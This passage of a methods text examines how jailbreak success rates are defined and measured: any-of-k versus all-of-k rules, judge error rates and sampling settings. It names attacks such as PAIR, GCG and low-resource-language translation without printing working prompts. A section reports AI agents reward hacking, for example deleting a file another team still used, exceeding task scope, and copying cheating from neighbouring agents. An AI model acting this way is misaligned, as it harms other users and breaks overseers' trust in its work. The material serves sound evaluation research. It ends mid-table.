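For a whole test set, the all-of-k rate is the average of $p^k$ over the goals. If $p$ follows a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution, this average is $B(a+k,b)/B(a,b)$, derived in the same way as the any-of-k rate. For Beta(1,4) and $k = 10$, it is 1 in 1,001. The table applies both rules to the three test sets from the previous section, which all have a one-shot rate of 20%.

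| Rule | Every goal has p = 20% | p follows Beta(1,4) | A fifth of goals always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| any-of-10 | 89% | 71% | 20% |
| all-of-10 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 20% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that varying difficulty can only raise the all-of-$k$ rate above the $k$th power of the mean rate. This is why the middle column is about ten thousand times higher than the first. The paper suggests using the gap as a warning that the attempts do not share one success probability.

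In the middle column, 71% and 0.1% describe the same goals, attack and target, but they don't conflict because they measure different things. The 71% measures how exposed the target is to ten attempts. The 0.1% measures how dependable the attack is, which matters, for example, to an engineer who wants a test case that fails every time.

All-of-k is a cautious rule in *τ-bench* because the agent under test gets credit only if it succeeds every time. Applied to jailbreaks, the same rule favors the target model, because a single refusal in ten attempts counts as a failed attack. A developer who wants the model to refuse consistently should measure how often it refuses all ten times, which is 100% minus the any-of-10 rate.

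### The patient attacker

Defenders of the any-of-k rate object that the all-of-k rate misses attacks that work. If an input succeeds half the time, an attacker needs two attempts on average, yet the input has only a 0.1% chance of passing an all-of-10 test. Even an input that succeeds nine times in ten passes only 35% of the time. An input must succeed on about 93% of attempts to have an even chance of passing.

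A rule that counts only repeatable success can miss real failures. In the prompt-injection competition, only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours that the organisers scored. Someone who discarded them as flukes would have wrongly called the model safe on those 13 behaviours.

Reliability matters to some attackers. An attacker who will be banned after a single failure has one chance, so the relevant figure is the one-shot rate. All-of-$k$ fits only an attacker who needs $k$ successes in a row and cannot retry any of them, such as one whose ten-step plan fails at the first refusal. Few people typing into a chatbot are in that situation.

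Requiring repeatable success makes more sense as a way to sort reports than as a measure of danger, and even for sorting, the threshold needs to be chosen carefully. Planted text that hijacks one agent in twenty falls far below OpenAI's 50% threshold, but it is still dangerous if the attacker can reach thousands of agents at once.

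## The view that a rate must first say what it estimates

The same attack on the same target can score 71% under the any-of-10 rule and 0.1% under the all-of-10 rule, and a paper may report either number as its attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research start from this ambiguity in a January 2026 paper. They argue that testers must first decide what quantity a rate should estimate, and they don't favour either rule. Two rates then support a claim like "this model is safer" only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities.

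Their analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these percentages because they are evidence about future patients. Statisticians call the quantity in the wider population the estimand and the figure from the sample the estimate. If the 65% measured survival after two years and the 40% survival after three, the comparison would be invalid no matter how many patients were in the trial. A competent medical study would never make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues think it is common in jailbreak research.

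### What fixes the quantity

Computer security has the idea of a threat model, a description of whom a system must withstand and what they can do. Chouldechova and colleagues write a probabilistic version with three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

The success criterion $s$ is an ideal verdict on whether a response is the undesirable behaviour. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. In a real test, a judge stands in for $s$ and a finite test set stands in for $\mathcal{D}$.

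The rule for combining attempts completes the definition. If $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the responses to $k$ attempts at a goal $P$, the any-of-k estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{i \le k} s(R_i; P) = 1\right].$$

The maximum is 1 as soon as one response succeeds. Setting $k = 1$ gives the one-shot estimand.

A comparison of two rates is conceptually coherent if comparing their estimands would be relevant to the claim. It has measurement validity if each rate measures its estimand. Measurement validity can fail, for example, when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's.

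The distribution of goals is the hardest part to specify in practice. Sampling theory requires a population to sample from, and nobody has a list of the harmful requests that attackers will make. Researchers write their own test goals or collect them from earlier test sets. A tester can still name the fixed list of goals that a rate describes, but generalizing from that list to other harmful requests requires judgement.

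### 392 responses against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an established one, GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were measured differently. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they drew one response per goal.

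The 0.89 is therefore close to an any-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. With 392 draws, even an input that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the 58-point gap doesn't establish which attack is better. GCG produces 500 successive inputs for each goal, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of them and counting the goal as a success if any works.

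Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some sampling configurations make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B with the same 100 goals and 49 configurations, but drew 49 responses under every configuration to separate the configuration's effect from that of repeated draws. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, and also when top-k and top-p allowed more tokens.

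This is because, at higher temperatures, many goals became less likely to succeed on a given draw, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. Suppose that at a low temperature two goals in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. Both the one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate are 20%. If a higher temperature changes the success probabilities to 60% for those two goals and 10% for the other eight, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is over 99%. Recording the temperature therefore matters much more for the any-of-49 rate than for the one-shot rate.

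### Plain repetition as a baseline

An attack should do better than resending the unmodified harmful request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, giving each attack about 50 tries per goal but the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded for 31% of goals and the best attack for 88%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. The rate was 83%, well above that of most of the 17 attacks, many of which scored below 60%. They recommend that anyone reporting an any-of-$k$ rate for a new attack show that it clearly beats $k$ plain repeats.

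The 83% figure also has problems. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, though they expect the two judges to mostly agree. With 160 goals, chance could move the figure by about 6 points either way. Sampling fifty responses per goal also makes a false success more likely, and text sampled at temperature 2.0 can be strange. The result is good evidence that repetition is a strong competitor under this rule, but much weaker evidence that the best attack adds nothing.

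The goals are questionable too. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests to violate providers' usage policies, but one of the requests about adult content asks for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and contrasted them with OpenAI's ban on such uses. Answering a harmless question is not a failure, so these rates partly measure ordinary helpfulness.

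Readers can rarely correct such problems afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the necessary detail. If a log records the verdict on every attempt, a reader can calculate the one-shot, any-of-k or all-of-k rate from it, but converting one published percentage into another requires knowing how success varied across goals.

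### Attacks with many settings

Many attacks have settings of their own, such as a choice of template or a number of rounds. In their May 2026 position paper, Maple and colleagues accept that the best configuration's ASR is a meaningful figure, since it is the most an attacker achieved with any single configuration. They want researchers to publish two more figures beside it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) captures how far the best configuration is above the average one:

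$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}.$$

Union Coverage (UC) is the share of goals that at least one configuration achieved:

$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of configurations, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the goals on which configuration $v$ succeeded and $\mathcal{P}$ all the goals.

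In an example with five goals and three configurations, configuration A succeeds on goals 1, 2 and 3, B on goals 3 and 4, and C on goal 1 only. The three ASRs are 60%, 40% and 20%, with a mean of 40%, so the VSM is (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33. Together the configurations succeed on goals 1 to 4, so UC is 80%.

Maple and colleagues calculated both figures for two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, using 100 goals from HarmBench.

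| Attack and target | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

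A developer who saw only the 17% in the last row would miss more than half of the goals that some configuration achieved.

The VSM depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. In the Mistral-7B test of bijection learning, 30 of the 36 configurations did poorly, and an attacker who noticed this would stop using them. The other six had ASRs between 49% and 81%, with a mean of about 66%. Restricting the calculation to those six lowers the VSM from 0.80 to 0.19, but lowers UC only from 100% to 95%. Researchers who report a mean over configurations should explain how they weighted them, just as they should for a mean over goals.

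UC has the same problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found in the comparison with GCG. It tries 36 configurations on each goal and counts a success if any of them works, but the table compares this rate with that of a single configuration tried once. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that different configurations succeed on different goals. However, they did not try the best configuration 36 times per goal, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from repetition.

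In their PAIR results with one round on Mistral-7B, three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of goals, and at least one succeeded on 48%. If the templates succeeded independently, we would expect $1 - 0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76$, or 49%. This rough check shows no particular tendency for the templates to complement each other, so three tries with one of them might have done about as well. UC still helps a developer decide which goals to protect, but it is less useful as evidence that an attacker needs varied templates.

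### How uncertain a rate is

A well-defined rate still comes from a limited number of attempts. For the invented report of three successes in ten, a common choice is the Wilson interval. To construct it, one considers every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts, this gives

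$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.3$ and $n = 10$, the interval is about 11% to 60%. The 7% to 65% given earlier for the same report comes from an exact method, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and so usually gives wider intervals. Either interval is fine as long as the report also gives the counts, so that readers can calculate the other.

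When no attempts succeed, the rule of three approximates the earlier calculation with logarithms. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the highest true success rate compatible with $n$ failed attempts at the 95% level is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. A developer who sees no successes in 100 attempts can therefore rule out success rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

Such intervals account only for sampling error. If Huang and colleagues' 0.89 and 0.31 each came from 100 goals, their Wilson intervals would be about 81% to 94% and 23% to 41%. The difference would be highly significant, but the first rate counts a goal as a success if any of 392 attempts works, while the second allows only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues accordingly worry more about bias and mismeasurement than about sampling error.

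### Many attempts at few goals

A tester learns a lot about a goal by attempting it repeatedly, but very little about other goals. After 100 attempts at each of ten goals, the tester has 1,000 verdicts, which statisticians call clustered data, but only ten goals to generalise from.

Suppose the tester wants the one-shot rate for a broad class of requests, and draws $G$ goals from that class with $m$ attempts at each. If $p$ is the success probability of a goal, the standard error of the estimated rate is

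$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{G} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}{Gm}}.$$

More attempts per goal shrink only the second term. If $p$ follows the Beta(1,4) distribution used earlier, with a mean of 20%, the variance of $p$ is about 0.027 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.133. The same budget of 1,000 attempts then gives quite different precision:

| Goals | Attempts per goal | Approximate 95% margin |
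|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.5 points |

Treating the 1,000 attempts at ten goals as independent would give a margin of 2.5 points, about four times too narrow. Even unlimited attempts at those goals would leave the margin at about 10 points.

If the tester cares only about these ten goals, perhaps because a company has listed the ten things its chatbot must never do, the first term disappears and 1,000 attempts give a margin of about 2 points. A reader cannot know which margin applies unless the report states which goals the rate is meant to cover.

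### Agents that cheat without an attacker

Flaws that involve no attacker raise the same questions. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

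Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. This is a one-shot rate that weights each scenario equally, which suits a customer who wants to know how often an agent will cheat on tasks like these. The average doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and a customer can avoid the problem by not using it for that kind of task.

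Faisal calls the 0.8% a share of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. According to the same article, each scenario variant was run five times, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is barely outside this interval and has its own uncertainty, so the order of these two models is not secure. Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, is clearly worse than both.

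Other parts of the tracker use different rates. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For its public competitions, it reports breaks per attempt and counts every user message as an attempt. In one set of competition figures, participants achieved 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) achieved at least one break. Both percentages are correct, but neither is comparable with the cheating score.

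Definitions of cheating also vary between organisations. The UK's AISI counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something explicitly prohibited by the rules. It checks each run with a language model, which can miss cases, so it treats the results as lower bounds. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* by the Chinese technology journalist 茄子 (2026). Claude Opus 5 also scored 14.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the two figures come from different tasks, definitions and detectors, so they are not evidence that the models cheat equally often.

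The comparison is sounder within AISI's own tests, though less decisive than a ranking suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 60 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54. If the runs are treated as independent, the Wilson intervals for the three models overlap, at about 11% to 18%, 10% to 16% and 9% to 15%. NIST gives a similar caution in its own review of cheating on benchmarks, asking readers to treat its figures as a picture of what its current tool detected rather than as an absolute claim about any model.

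A small change to the instructions can move a cheating rate from one extreme to the other. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) reports telling OpenAI's Astra that a test measured its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program available on the machine in all 20 runs. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and the model used the program in none of five runs. Five runs without the program are consistent with a true rate as high as 45%, but 20 out of 20 rules out rates below about 86%, so the change is too large to be chance. The original 100% is a cheating rate only if the first instruction prohibited the program, and Hoang thinks a model could reasonably have read it as allowing the program.

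A report of a rate also needs to state whether other agents were present. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team. Agents in the same network are also not independent, so 256 of them provide much less evidence than 256 separate runs.

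### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming done to find examples need not produce a rate. Their argument applies when someone uses success rates to compare models or attacks.

Even an example needs a success criterion, because the developer has to agree that the output is a failure, but it doesn't need a distribution of goals or an interval.

The reporter whose input worked three times out of ten might add that it worked only once in ten attempts on a competitor's chatbot, and conclude that the competitor is safer. This comparison additionally requires matching settings, the same success criterion for both chatbots, and more data. If the input were equally likely to work on both, four successes in twenty attempts would still split at least as unevenly as three to one, in one direction or the other, about 58% of the time. Even a thousand attempts on each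 chatbot would settle the question only for the one request tested.

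## How far the judge decides the result

A fair comparison of two chatbots needs the same success criterion for both, and in practice the judge determines that criterion. Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every jailbreak paper gets its attack success rate (ASR) from an automated judge rather than from people. Replacing one judge with another can change the ASR by more than 90 percentage points.

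### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches a response for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it can't distinguish a useful answer from nonsense.

A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples for this one task, such as the Llama Guard models in *The Great Pretender*. It may do badly on responses that differ from its training examples.

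A rubric judge is a general language model that follows written scoring instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published a rubric that asks whether the response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, the score is

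$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. A response with middling ratings of 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5, so it fails if the tester requires a score above 0.5 and passes if the tester requires at least 0.5.

Researchers usually check automated judges against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 responses, about $1.84 each. Their rubric judge could score nearly 3,800 responses, from a dozen attacks on 313 requests, for less than a dollar.

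### The same attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They used the same 50 harmful requests on each model, giving 150 cases per attack. Their judges were a keyword rule, a classifier from Huang and colleagues' 2023 study, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric and a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the ASR averaged over the three models.

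| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

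The attack in the top row translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final responses, they found that 31 of the 50 were only translations of the request back into English. A translation contains no refusal, so the keyword rule counts it as a success.

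The order of the judges from most lenient to strictest changes with the attack. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, which ranked second under the rubric judge. Even the keyword rule is sometimes stricter than the rubric judge. For the persuasion attack on Vicuna, the rubric judge accepted all 50 goals and the keyword rule only 46, presumably because some useful answers also contained an apology or a warning.

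Vicuna ranked as most vulnerable under all three judges, so this study doesn't show that the judge can change a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier case in which the ranking of two models reversed. Under a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues kept the rubric judge but changed the number of attempts each attack got. Rewriting had originally run five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%, while DeepInception had scored 32% with a single response. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Running fewer searches gave rewriting both fewer attempts and fewer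 starting points, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Another follow-up combined many attempts with different judges. The researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. By manual inspection, it was about 42%, though the researchers call this an informal and subjective observation. Some responses that passed the keyword rule were incoherent text with a few words related to the request.

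Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment, so they don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. Chance could easily explain the order of DeepInception and AutoDAN under the rubric judge, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between 144 and 4 successes in 150 cases.

The judges' tasks also differed slightly, which is a more serious limitation. For attacks with several responses per goal, the keyword rule counted a success if any response passed and the rubric judge took the highest score, but the classifier received only one response, chosen by a separate model. The table therefore compares whole procedures rather than the judges alone. Qwen3-30B also helped to construct two of the attacks, and the researchers did not systematically check its verdicts against human labels. They acknowledge that disagreement between judges does not show which is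 wrong, and that results from three small models and 50 requests may not carry over to commercial systems. Their reading of the 31 translations is good evidence against the keyword rule in that case, but they did not do a similar check for the other rows.

### An attempt to reproduce a 43% result on GPT-4

Translation attacks had already caused a dispute about judging. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic and reported an ASR of 43% against GPT-4. Human judges counted a response as a success if the model engaged with the request on-topic. They labelled another 12% of responses "unclear", a category for nonsense and similar responses.

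Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result. The original paper had printed only the beginning of one striking response, so they sent the same request to the same GPT-4 snapshot at temperature 0. The output still varied, and they published three complete versions. All three began much like the printed excerpt, but none contained useful information. More generally, they found the attack's outputs vacuous or incoherent.

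In one sense the reproduction succeeded, because the same input again got GPT-4 to engage with the request. Yong and colleagues' rule would probably count all three outputs as successes, while Souly and colleagues would count none. More reruns can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what counts as success. However, Yong and colleagues say in their abstract that GPT-4 provided "actionable items", which an on-topic response need not contain. Souly and colleagues published reruns of only one request, so they offer no figure to replace the 43%.

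They also tested how well automated judges agree with people. Five people rated each of the 1,361 responses from 17 attacks and four models, and the median rating served as the reference. The table shows each judge's average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

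| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier harmfulness prompt | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The keyword rule tended to favour the attacks that people rated lowest. Souly and colleagues think this is because attacks that overcome refusals also make models less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin.

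The rubric's designers ran the test, which might be a reason to discount its good result, but the HarmBench classifier came from another team and did nearly as well. An average error near zero can hide errors that cancel out. On responses that people rated at least partly harmful, the rubric judge's score was too high or too low by about 0.2.

### How a judge's errors bias a rate

A judge can miss a real success or report a false one. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, real successes contribute $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ to the observed rate and failures contribute $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$. With one response per goal, the expected result is

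$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Each gives a harmful response half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The errors fall differently, however:

| Out of 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
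| Harmful responses the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses the judge counts | 8 | 15 |
| Observed ASR | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and publishing its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

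For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30). Both equal 0.5.

The correction only works with error rates measured on the system being corrected. If the tester also used system B's error rates for system A, A's corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 27%, and the apparent gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.60 widens a 10-point margin of error to about 17 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

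False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, and a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The observed rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes will be false.

Error rates are likely to vary between systems and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified as harmful. This rarely happened with other models. Another judge accepted responses that contained only a special end-of-text marker. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used 6,642 human-verified labels and found that judges become unreliable when the target, the attack and the style of the output change, all of which jailbreak studies vary on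 purpose.

### Why more attempts magnify false positives

The any-of-k rule magnifies false positives, as do the long automated searches described earlier. If none of the $k$ responses is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is $1-(1-\text{FPR})^k$. With an FPR of 2% and 50 attempts, this chance is 64%.

Missed successes distort the result less than false alarms do. If five of the responses are harmful and the judge catches each with probability 76%, as for system A, the chance that it misses all five is less than 0.1%. More attempts therefore raise the observed rate on balance, even if the judge makes as many misses as false alarms on single responses.

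This casts some doubt on the rubric judge's 50% for unchanged requests. If the judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce that result even with no real successes. The informal manual figure of 42% suggests that many of the successes were real, but there is no other evidence on this.

Testers seldom know the FPR precisely enough to correct for this. If a judge wrongly accepts 2 of 100 harmless responses in a validation test, the 95% Wilson interval for its FPR is about 0.6% to 7%. Over 50 attempts, that gives a chance of at least one false success between about 24% and 97%. The errors may also cluster on a few goals, in which case the formula overstates that chance.

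A better remedy is for a person to read the response behind each reported success. A test with 50 goals requires reading at most 50 responses, even if the target model produced thousands. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using one judge to guide the attack and another for the final verdict, since the search may find harmless responses that the first judge marks as successes.

### A government test tool with an unset temperature

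A language model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues found this at high temperatures, and testers may not know what temperature their judge runs at.

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found this problem in aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2026). The tool's code called the judge without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time, so an item could pass a safety test one day and fail it the next although nothing had changed.

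Tamba tested the judge at temperature 0 and other settings in 690 calls to models from two providers. Verdicts flipped less often at temperature 0, but one or two of the seven borderline items remained unstable even when the judge could choose only the most likely token.

The rounding errors described earlier are one likely cause. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) adds another. In models that send each token through only some of their internal components, other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which components process it. The paper did not test how much each cause contributes, and customers of a hosted model can't see any of them.

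Judges of ordinary answers show the same pattern. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Tamba's seven items were borderline cases, so the results are weak evidence of how far a whole benchmark score would move. If the judge's verdicts on seven items in a test of 100 were coin flips and its verdicts on the rest were consistent, the total would typically vary by only a point or so. Inconsistency is more dangerous when a single item, or a total close to a threshold, decides whether a company may release a model.

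Users can't set the temperature on some newer judges. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, says it ignores the setting for Opus 4.7. A log could therefore show a temperature of 0 that never took effect.

The remaining option is to run the judge several times. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs and publishing the share of items on which the verdict changed. A majority vote helps if the judge gives one verdict more often than the other. For example, a judge that calls a response harmful 70% of the time will reach that verdict in about 84% of five-run votes. If the judge is evenly split, the majority verdict is as random as a single run, and a person should decide.

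A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. The keyword rule always classifies a given text the same way, but it had the largest average error in Souly and colleagues' comparison.

### What to record about the judge

"Judged by GPT-4" is too vague for anyone to repeat the judging. A checker needs the judge's exact version, full prompt and settings, including any left at their defaults. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a "Judge Card" that includes the model snapshot and the date of the check, because a provider may change a hosted judge later. A judge that runs on the tester's own machine avoids this problem, which is one reason Souly and colleagues released a small downloadable version of theirs.

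The record also needs the rule that turns the judge's output into a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier write-up of their study omitted the rescaling step from its scoring equation. If someone applied the 0.5 threshold to unscaled ratings, which start at 1, every response that wasn't a refusal would count as a success.

Reports should give the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack, with the number of human labels used to estimate each one. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for testing judges. Someone still has to label responses from the actual test, because StrongREJECT's good results with one model don't show that the same rubric works with Qwen3-30B.

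Saved outputs are probably the most valuable part of the record. With them, a reader who doubts the judge can apply a different one, or a stricter definition of harm, without access to the target model, even after the provider has changed or withdrawn it. The outputs may contain dangerous details, so the tester may have to share them privately with the developer instead of publishing them.

In the invented report, the company knew only that an input had worked three times out of ten. If the reporter had used an automated judge with a 10% false positive rate, ten harmless outputs would have produced three or more "successes" about 7% of the time. If the report had included the three outputs, the company could have ruled this out by reading them for a few minutes.

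## Whether temperature, seeds and system prompts must be recorded

Even if a company agrees that the three outputs are harmful, it still has to run the input itself. To do this under the same conditions, it needs the reporter's settings, but researchers disagree about how much those settings matter.

Monteuuis and colleagues complain that most papers neither fix nor report the target's temperature. They suggest that a jailbreak with a 10% success rate at temperature 0 might reach 40% at temperature 1. In their own tests, however, raising the temperature did not consistently raise or lower success rates, which would make the omission fairly harmless. But *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found an attack whose success rate went from 2% to 20% when the temperature changed. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared 49 sampling configurations, the any-of-49 rate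 rose with temperature while the one-shot rate mostly stayed flat.

### How one rate can stay flat while another rises

A toy model makes these results fit together. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and only two tokens compete for that place. Let $d$ be the refusing token's score minus the complying token's score. Because the software divides scores by the temperature $T$, the chance of a harmful answer is

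$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d/T}}.$$

A higher temperature moves this chance towards 50%, up from 0% if the model leans towards refusal ($d > 0$) and down from 100% if it leans towards answering ($d < 0$). The table shows one goal of each kind, with $d = 2$ and $d = -2$.

| Temperature | Goal the model tends to refuse | Goal it tends to answer | One-shot rate | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
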